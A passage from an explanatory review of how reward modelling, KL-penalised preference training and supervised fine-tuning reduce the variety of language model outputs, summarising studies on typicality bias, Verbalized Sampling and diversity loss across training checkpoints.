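The raters' disagreement also remains in the data until each answer is reduced to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, using a dataset in which some votes concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness votes, and 77 percent when it was trained on the harmlessness votes. On the combined data the figure fell to 53 percent, so the model had picked up the conflict although nobody had labelled it.

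They then judged each answer by the bottom end of its range. On prompts designed to elicit harm, this reduced how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25 percent with ordinary scores to 13 percent in the best case. That caution makes sense for safety, but applied to style it can lead to bland prose, even if the reward model represents disagreement in full. It would favour sentence C even more strongly, because some raters rank A last and others rank B last.

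### What β does to a narrow majority

Once the answers have scores, developers adjust the language model to raise its average reward. If they did nothing else, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before preference training:

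J(π) = average of R(y) − β × average of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and R(y) is its reward. Both averages are over the answers that the model being trained produces. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The probabilities that maximise J are

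π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to one. To check this, substitute the formula back into J, which becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative, by the same fact about logarithms as in the pretraining proof, so J is largest when π equals π*. DPO rests on the same formula.

Now take two answers that start out equally likely, of which 55 percent of raters prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry gap is log(55/45), about 0.20, so after training the odds in favour of the first answer are (55/45) to the power 1/β:

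| β | Majority's answer | Minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces the vote exactly, so training on pooled preferences can in principle yield a faithful mixture of the raters' tastes. A β of 0.05 raises the vote's odds of 55 to 45 to the twentieth power. The same happens with the four sentences. If they start out equally likely and the two groups are the same size, C gets 40 percent of the probability at a β of 1 and 99 percent at 0.1. At the lower setting, nearly every user would receive C, which both groups scored well but neither scored highest.

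Real votes are often less close than 55 to 45. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68 and 72 percent of the time. If every comparison had split 80 to 20, two raters chosen at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At a β of 0.2, that split becomes 99.9 to 0.1.

No row of the table shows the model writing a sentence somewhere between the two answers. The majority's answer replaces the minority's, so the minority loses its share of the output. The averaging claim is therefore right that pooled preferences reduce range when β is low, but wrong that the result is a mean. A model with little range can still have a distinctive voice, because the winning answer can be peculiar. If slightly more than half of raters like the word "shimmering", a trained model may use it far more often than any of them would.

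Pooling is not even necessary for this. A group that agrees 95 to 5 produces a wider gap in scores than a divided one, and at a β of 0.2 the minority's answer all but vanishes. A single rater with firm tastes would narrow a model faster still. Disagreement among raters slows the collapse, which makes it hard to blame the narrowing on the mere fact that developers average over many people. (Experiments that reward a single viewpoint, discussed later, test what happens when the signal points one way.)

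These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. They also assume that training reaches the optimum the formula describes. A real run may stop well before that point, leaving more variety than the formula predicts, and imperfect optimisation may remove some variety that the formula would keep.

### The same formula as a safeguard and as a cause

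Korbak and colleagues saw the KL penalty as the solution to collapse. They noticed that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. On this reading, preference training updates the base model's distribution instead of looking for one best answer. They thought this explained why the penalised method keeps "the fluency and diversity of the original LM".

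Three years later, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) started from the same formula and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that even with unlimited computing, good data and perfect optimisation, the best possible solution concentrates on very few answers under common settings. The algebra is the same in both papers. A Bayesian update preserves variety only when the evidence is weak, and a small β makes the evidence very strong.

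GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse, and both follow from the ratio between two answers in the optimal distribution:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

Small differences in reward have exponential effects on how likely an answer is. Suppose two answers were equally likely before preference training and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, that answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

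The other reason applies when two answers earn equal rewards, as two correct answers do when a program marks mathematical answers right or wrong. The last term is then zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β.

Whether the second case counts as "collapse" depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability, which is a sensible aim for discovering new proofs or molecules. For preserving human voices, the natural standard is the mixture of answers people write, so a ratio of 15 to 1 is right if 15 times as many people write the first answer. One of the two mechanisms therefore shrinks the range left by pretraining, while the other preserves the proportions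 among equally rewarded answers.

A low β does not always favour common answers. In one of their simulations, the more common of two good answers had a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 but was initially six to seven times less likely. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation the rarer answer did become the more likely one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. A weak penalty will therefore make unusual writing more likely if raters really do like it better, and the answers that are lost will be those that score slightly lower, whether or not they are common.

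GX-Chen and colleagues show that a KL penalty in either direction can have an optimum with one peak or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. KL divergence is not symmetric, and some engineers had suspected that the direction of the penalty was at fault. The standard version, reverse KL, is thought to favour a single peak, while forward KL is thought to cover them all. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they conclude that the objective itself induces the collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

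*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model allows keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because it holds even for an answer with one chance in 10⁴³, which no user will ever see.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the target, so they change the target. Their method picks a common, high-scoring answer as an anchor and adds a bonus to the reward of every other good answer, with larger bonuses for rarer answers. The bonus cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. They report better quality and more variety in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*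 (2026) also traces the pressure to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty "merely opposes". Its remedy divides an answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward. If the rewards were the raters' vote shares, 55 and 45 percent, this method would preserve the split. Narrowing therefore comes from the objective that developers usually choose, and other objectives for learning from ratings can avoid it.

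### Typicality bias

When people rather than programs judge answers, two equally good sentences may not receive equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour text that feels familiar. They base this on psychological research which found, for example, that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

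R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. R_true is the answer's real quality. The log probability under a base model stands in for familiarity, and α measures how much raters care about it. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one. Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, and the model's probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to the power γ and then rescaled. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same mathematical form. A γ of 6 corresponds to a temperature of one sixth, except that γ acts on whole answers and training builds it into the model.

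Suppose that 40 percent of writers call the sea "calm" and 5 percent call it "bored", that raters find the two equally good, and that α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Then γ is 6, and the ratio of "calm" to "bored" rises from 8 to 1 to more than 260,000 to 1. The effect is smaller when the words are similarly common. If 55 percent of writers say "gentle" and 45 percent say "murderous", "gentle" ends up at 77 percent. Typicality bias therefore reduces the share of rare expressions the most, even when raters like them just as much.

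To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured each answer's familiarity by its probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more familiar answers tended to be rated more helpful, which should not have happened if raters cared only about correctness. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM, each give or take 0.07.

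These estimates are good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability, so some of the estimated α could reflect real quality. The estimate of 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

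Unlike Borda aggregation, typicality bias doesn't require raters to disagree. If every rater shared the same mild liking for familiar prose, a larger or more varied pool would not dilute it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that the problem persists as the preference data grow. Typicality bias is therefore a precise mechanism by which systems could come to privilege what Sourati and colleagues call "central tendencies", but it is specific to preference training and favours the mode.

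A preference for what people usually write also explains some chatbot habits better than others. Zhang and colleagues asked for short stories that begin with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three directly prompted examples they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. A missing lover is a typical story, but Elara is hardly a typical name in human fiction, so this preference does not easily explain the name. The training examples may explain it better. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a similar stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

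### Recovering variety with a prompt

If preference training only sharpened the distribution, much of the original variety might still be inside the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover it with a prompting technique called Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one every time, but it gave five different jokes when they asked for five with their probabilities.

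Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any request. It gives the most likely joke when asked for one joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives the most likely description of a distribution, which contains several jokes and may resemble the spread the model learned in pretraining.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, comparing it with a direct request and with a plain request for a list of five. To measure variety, they converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how dissimilar the texts were on average, where 100 percent is the maximum. People also rated the variety of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

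| Task and measure | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic score, Verbalized Sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. Asking for a plain list, without mentioning probabilities, achieved more than half of that gain on every task and nearly 90 percent of it for jokes. Human raters saw almost no improvement in the stories from a plain list, but a clear one when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For jokes, the list produced nearly all of the gain in the human ratings too.

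Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the base model's variety could be recovered in poems, using Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. After preference training with DPO, direct requests retained 23.8 percent of the base model's variety, while Verbalized Sampling retained 66.8 percent. So at least part of the apparently permanent loss depended on how the user asked. The missing third is harder to interpret, because some of the variety in base models comes from off-topic output, and nobody would want all of that back.

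Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring the mixture itself with 40 factual questions that each have many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". They drew 100 replies to each question. Direct requests produced about 10 percent of the possible answers, and Verbalized Sampling produced 67 percent, while the share of correct replies fell only from 100 to 96 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 stated probabilities for the fifty states, its figures, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appears in a large public collection of pretraining text. The model had thus learned the frequencies in such text fairly accurately, but direct requests kept returning California and Texas.

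Verbalized Sampling also produced more varied characters. In one experiment, models played people whom a persuader asked to donate part of a small payment to charity. When prompted directly, the simulated people tended to agree politely. With Verbalized Sampling, some hesitated or refused, including one who kept the full two dollars because groceries were tight. The spread of donations moved closer to that of real participants, though the simulated people still used more complicated language. These results don't show that a model can reproduce any particular donor.

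Verbalized Sampling takes more time and computing per request, and smaller models sometimes write worse when they have to produce several candidates and estimate probabilities at once. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from it as smaller ones, so the method has become more useful as models have improved.

But it does not fix the model's ordinary behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this gap between describing and sampling to post-training for instruction following. A researcher who simulates a survey by asking such a model for one respondent at a time can keep getting much the same person, even if the model could describe the whole population. Requests to a chatbot for a single sentence about the sea can likewise keep producing much the same sentence.

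## Experiments that follow one model through its training stages

The theory predicts that a base model holds a wide mixture of voices and that post-training narrows it. Researchers can test this because some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They can give each checkpoint the same task and see when the answers become more alike. Most of these studies find that a finished assistant gives less varied answers than the model it came from, but they attribute the narrowing to different stages.

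### Base models and finished assistants

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on tasks that reward unpredictability. They used the base model, Meta's own assistant, and three checkpoints of Tülu 3, which other developers built on the same base. The checkpoints were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

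When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model's answers were much closer to an even spread, though 7 was still the most common. Tuning seems to have exaggerated a preference the base model already had, presumably from people's writing, since people also favour 7.

The models also played rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the likeliest move. Choosing at random protects a player against such an opponent, and predictable players lose. These are the results for the models with 70 billion parameters, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

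| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| A perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |

In rock paper scissors, DPO lowered the model's score by about twice as many points as SFT did, but in hide and seek, SFT lowered it more. So even for a single model, the stage that lowers the score most depends on the task.

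West and Potts came closer to testing voice by having crowd workers compare four-line poems by the base model, the finished Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine and synapses, whereas one of the tuned models began with "Rich aroma fills the air". Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality. The sample was small, with five poems per model on each topic. The two assistants seemed to share a style even though they came from different developers, which suggests that they became more alike as well as less varied.

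*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) used a test of whether varied answers come from many people with different views or from one person who cannot decide. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", answering twice for each word. Two strangers' answers will differ more than one person's two answers if each person has a firm idea of their own, but only as much if everyone has the same vague idea. The score measures the gap between these two differences, and for people it averaged 15.8.

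Murthy and colleagues used each of several models to simulate populations of 150 people, and no model came near the human score. Preference training lowered the score by only about half a point on average, so most of the shortfall was already present in models that had only been instruction-tuned. The study compares aligned models with these instruction-tuned models, not with base models, although people sometimes cite it that way. The researchers tried one base model, Llama 2, but left it out because it gave so many invalid answers. They nevertheless extend the claim to base models in their summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025).

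They also tried to simulate different individuals by giving the model a race, gender, home town, age and job for each one. Adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt raised diversity more than these descriptions did. Scrambled text doesn't describe anybody, so part of the score is probably noise, and demographic labels seem to be a weak way to recover diversity. The score is also a poor measure of commitment. A model that always answers "grey" and a model that answers at random would both have a small gap, though only the first has anything like a settled view.

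### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed breakdown by stage comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters in this version, whose developers trained it along three routes, or lineages:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models.
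- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct models both go through DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt from every checkpoint, on 15 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to short stories and questions about contested values. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt. As a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks, it changed like this:

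| Lineage | After SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

The round of SFT that produced Instruct increased variety from 38 percent of the base model's level to 62 percent. The figure of −38 for Instruct is the loss that remained relative to the base model. The increase fits the theory that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the mixture of writers in its examples, since more writers make a wider mixture than two do. But there are other possible explanations, because the Instruct data also covered different tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that simply retraining a narrowed model might restore some variety.

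DPO removed far more from the Instruct model, perhaps because more remained to be removed. Both lineages ended at nearly the same level, which suggests that better SFT data can delay the loss but not prevent it.

The RL-Zero result seems to conflict with the theory of preference training. Those models trained with no KL penalty, which by the formula should produce the most extreme concentration, yet they kept 93 percent of the base model's variety. This is probably because the runs stopped well short of the optimum that the formula describes. They solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model.

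Another measure of variety counts how many different word sequences the answers contain. For stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. A further measure estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. By that measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and 16 from either finished model amounted to about 2.6.

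The loss was especially steep for questions about contested values, where the finished Think model's answers had 78 percent less variety than the base model's. But its answers still often contradicted one another, according to a program that detects contradictions between texts. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several real positions or was merely incoherent. Either way, its answers had become more alike without settling on one position. The researchers also caution that their measures can show that the range of answers narrowed, but not which viewpoints disappeared.

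### Lost variety and removed mistakes

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, which are not worth preserving. On the arithmetic questions, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, so nearly half were wrong. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. If the average difference between answers fell by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among the correct ones, they would count 60 percent of the fall as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors.

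Real narrowing made up 83 percent of the apparent collapse for instructions with checkable formatting rules and 57 to 64 percent for mathematics. For two sets of programming problems it made up 38 percent and under 10 percent, because much of the apparent collapse there was the model learning to program correctly.

This method requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so it can't be used on the stories. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, compare stories in pairs. It picked the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half their comparisons. The finished models probably do write better stories in some respects, since base models often wander off the task. But the judge is itself a post-trained chatbot and may share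 the typicality bias of human raters.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models so uniform. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, but variety hardly changed. They infer that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and that users cannot fix it when they run the model. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because it tested just one change of format. Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, recovered much of the lost variety in Tülu 3's poems without retraining.

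### Thirty metaphors and a river

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing back to pretraining. (West is also an author of the study of random numbers and poems.) They started with 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each from several checkpoints. A score of 1 in this table would mean that all the answers to a request had the same meaning:

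| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is well established after SFT, before any preference training. Most of the requests that produced the most uniform answers after SFT also did so later. But the requests came from a collection already known to produce similar answers, and the comparison includes no base models, so it cannot show how much similarity SFT added.

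The scores also need a null baseline, which was about 0.70 to 0.72 in later comparisons of released models. If that baseline applies here, Tülu 3 scored barely above it after SFT, and most of its convergence came from DPO. The Olmo models scored well above it after SFT, which is less surprising if they too were trained on the narrow Think data.

Treating SFT as untouched by preferences is also a problem because many of the example answers in modern SFT data come from chatbots that have had preference training. A model that imitates those answers can inherit the effects of that training before its own preference training begins.

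To find out what SFT adds, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format, "[topic] is a [image]", and contained none of the topics or images being studied. They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. In one version, which adjusted all of the model's parameters, about 57 percent of the metaphors for time were rivers and 79 percent of those for nostalgia were photographs, but only about 20 percent of those for doubt were shadows.

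So the model had learned its preference for rivers somewhere other than those 30 examples. Pretraining is the obvious source, but it may not be the only influence. The researchers had used Claude to write the metaphors, so the examples could have taught the model to write as Claude does, even though none of them mentioned a river.

Next, they added one extra metaphor for each topic, in separate training runs. When the extra metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When it used the model's sixth favourite, the share reached only 1 to 12 percent. When the extra metaphors were about food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model never picked up the new images. It still called time a river in 48 percent of samples.

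From this, Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce it. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model started using it after about five to seven copies, and seven copies are less than 1 percent of such a small dataset. A single odd example may have little effect, but SFT can apparently teach a model a phrase that is repeated often enough. Real SFT data can contain far more repetition, as with the thousands of stories about Elias and a lighthouse in one open model's training data.

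### Finding the same clichés in base models

If the preference for rivers comes from pretraining, a base model without any fine-tuning should show it too. Fortier and colleagues tested this with three prompts. The simplest was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which produced varied completions, with images from rubber bands to worms. Another prompt first listed three well-known metaphors, including "Love is a battlefield where nobody wins". The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the unfinished sentence, as a chatbot might.

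With the chatbot's opening, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87 percent of its completions, while Olmo 3 called it a thief in 85 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3 called it a thief in 76 percent. All three models most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. The models shared no post-training that could explain this agreement, so it is some of the best evidence here that similarity between models can begin in pretraining.

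This is weaker evidence that prediction erases individual voices. A good predictor should use every clue about who is writing, and a cheerful offer of help is a strong clue that a conventional metaphor will follow. The examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When the examples were common metaphors, rivers made up 82 percent of the completions for time. When they were less conventional, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, rivers fell to 27 percent, and 71 percent of the completions were spread over 26 images other than rivers and thieves. The model could still produce unusual images, given a prompt that suggested a less conventional writer.

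The study also did not compare the models with people. If most people asked for a metaphor about time would call it a river or a thief, a model that does the same is matching them. Fortier and colleagues did find in a preliminary analysis that an image's frequency in pretraining text was not enough to predict which images a model would favour, so the models may be doing more than simple copying.

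Fine-tuning also changed some of Llama's favourite images. Those for time and doubt were the same with the chatbot prompt as after fine-tuning, but nostalgia went from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from a light to a compass. Pretraining seems to supply the clichés, while the prompt and the tuning data influence which of them becomes the default. Having a favourite cliché does not amount to commitment, since a model can call time a river in every answer without having a view about time.

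### Headings, bullet points and "delve into"

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, measures habits of style instead of ideas and concludes that alignment training does not cause these habits. The study covers 17 models, including four small ones that Mahapatra trained and 13 released ones. Mahapatra counts 24 features, such as semicolons, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts by each model, then divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of mostly human text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

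The released models used "in conclusion" about 50 times as often as the collection on average, and semicolons only 3 percent as often. For four base models, Mahapatra also tested a tuned version:

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
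| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not make the problem worse. But a p-value of 0.26 means only that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, not that there is no difference. The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and with only 24 features, whose ratios run from zero to over 2,000, even a large effect would be hard to detect. The Mistral pair also mixes two versions of the model. The paper describes extreme habits in tuned models yet reports no effect of tuning because Mahapatra treats an uncertain effect as absent.

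The largest increase is also doubtful because it depends heavily on the choice of human text used for comparison. More than four-fifths of the tuned OLMo model's average comes from a single feature, headings marked with the # symbol, which it used about 2,100 times as often as the human text. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with the text collection Dolma, but compared the Llama and Mistral models with the Pile, where headings are about 800 times as common as in Dolma. The tuned OLMo model would use headings only about 2.6 times as often as the Pile does.

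The choice of prompts also matters. All 15 asked for an analytical essay on a topic such as remote work or climate change, whereas the collections contain every kind of document. Human answers to the same prompts would also contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Mahapatra calls this mismatch "context shift" and considers it the main cause of the extreme ratios. That is plausible, but separating the effect of the genre from that of the model would require human essays on the same topics.

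One result is evidence against attributing the overuse entirely to post-training. Llama 3.1, a base model, used "delve into" more than any other model tested, at about 178 times the frequency in the Pile. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1's pretraining text may have included a good deal of chatbot writing. If so, overuse that began in one company's post-training could reach another company's base model through the web.

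These ratios show that the models' default prose differs from typical human text, which is one half of distinctness. The models also tend to exaggerate the same features, which makes them less distinct from one another. The ratios don't measure range, since a model could put a heading on every essay and still argue for a different position in each.

Mahapatra also tried to correct the habits during pretraining. The four small models, with 410 million parameters each, used the loss

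L = cross-entropy − λ × entropy

where the entropy is that of the model's own predictions. The extra term rewards a model for spreading its probability over more tokens, and λ sets the size of the reward. Perplexity, in the table below, is the exponential of the loss on human text. A perplexity of 48 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 48 equally likely tokens.

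| λ | Average style ratio | Perplexity | Share of four-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 | 80% |

Mahapatra concludes that the entropy term helps only when it is strong, and recommends a λ of 5. But the weakest setting, λ = 0.1, brought the average ratio closest to 1 and barely raised the perplexity. The evidence for the strong setting is also inconsistent. The ratios the paper lists for each feature average about 1.09 at λ = 0 and about 0.64 at λ = 5, which would make the model without the entropy term closer to human text.

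A perplexity of 787 is a serious drawback. Mahapatra regards it as a sign of diversity, but no human readers judged the texts, and a model that chose words almost at random would also produce many unique sequences. The remedy is risky because a large reward for entropy pulls the model away from the frequencies in human writing, which cross-entropy alone already favours, and towards giving every token the same probability.

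### Why the studies blame different stages

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured and how it dealt with base models:

| Study | What it measured | How it handled base models | Where it found the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and Potts | Predictability, originality | Gave short instructions and discarded invalid answers | SFT or DPO, depending on the game |
| Murthy and colleagues | Differences between simulated people | Left out the only one | Some in preference training, most of it earlier |
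| Karouzos and colleagues | Meaning, wording, contradiction | Used the same tasks and sampling settings | SFT for Think, SFT and DPO for Instruct |
| Fortier and colleagues | Ideas and images | Had them complete sentences, in a separate test | Present after SFT, traced to pretraining |
| Mahapatra | Frequency of stylistic habits | Gave the same essay instructions | No significant change from tuning |

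The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the stories from Olmo 3, variety rose by one measure and fell by another. The measures also respond to different kinds of training. A few examples can teach a model a format such as a bulleted list, but the preference for rivers seems to need no examples of rivers, so the two habits probably come from different stages.

The effect of SFT on variety also depends on the training examples. SFT reduced variety when two models had written the examples, and increased it when the same model then trained on a broader set. A finding that SFT reduces variety, or that it doesn't, therefore applies to a particular dataset and starting model.

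The hardest problem is how to prompt a base model fairly. With a bare instruction, some of the variety in the answers is confusion about the task. Adding examples or a chatbot's greeting clears up the confusion, but it also gives the model a type of writer to imitate, which narrows the answers. For Llama 3.1, the choice of prompt determines whether fine-tuning appears to make the model's metaphors for time more or less uniform. The fine-tuned model's metaphors were more uniform than those the base model produced from the unfinished sentence, which included rubber bands and worms. They were less uniform than those the base model produced after the chatbot's greeting, when 87 percent were rivers, compared with about 57 percent for the fine-tuned model.

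## Experiments that train on one author, viewpoint or written character

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's answers become more alike, but not why. Ordinary preference training pools many people's preferences and also optimises the model hard towards whatever scores best, so either could cause the narrowing. Training on a single source helps separate these causes because it still optimises the model but no longer averages over people. If averaging removes perspective, a model trained on one author or viewpoint should regain it. If optimisation alone narrows a model, a single source should narrow it too, perhaps even more, because nobody in the data disagrees.

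### Training towards one side of a disagreement

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether optimisation is enough. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence. Each dimension has two opposite poles.

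The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole of every dimension, for twelve runs in total. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on questions held out of training, including every question about work or family.

A neutral prompt showed which answer a model chose by default. To measure steerability, the researchers described a pole and told the model to answer accordingly, and they counted a question as a success only if the model could follow both poles. They also measured recognition, by describing a pole and asking which of the two answers expressed it. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 on the held-out questions:

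| | Before training | After SFT towards one pole | After extra training in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first figure is 50 percent by construction, since every dimension has one run in each direction.)

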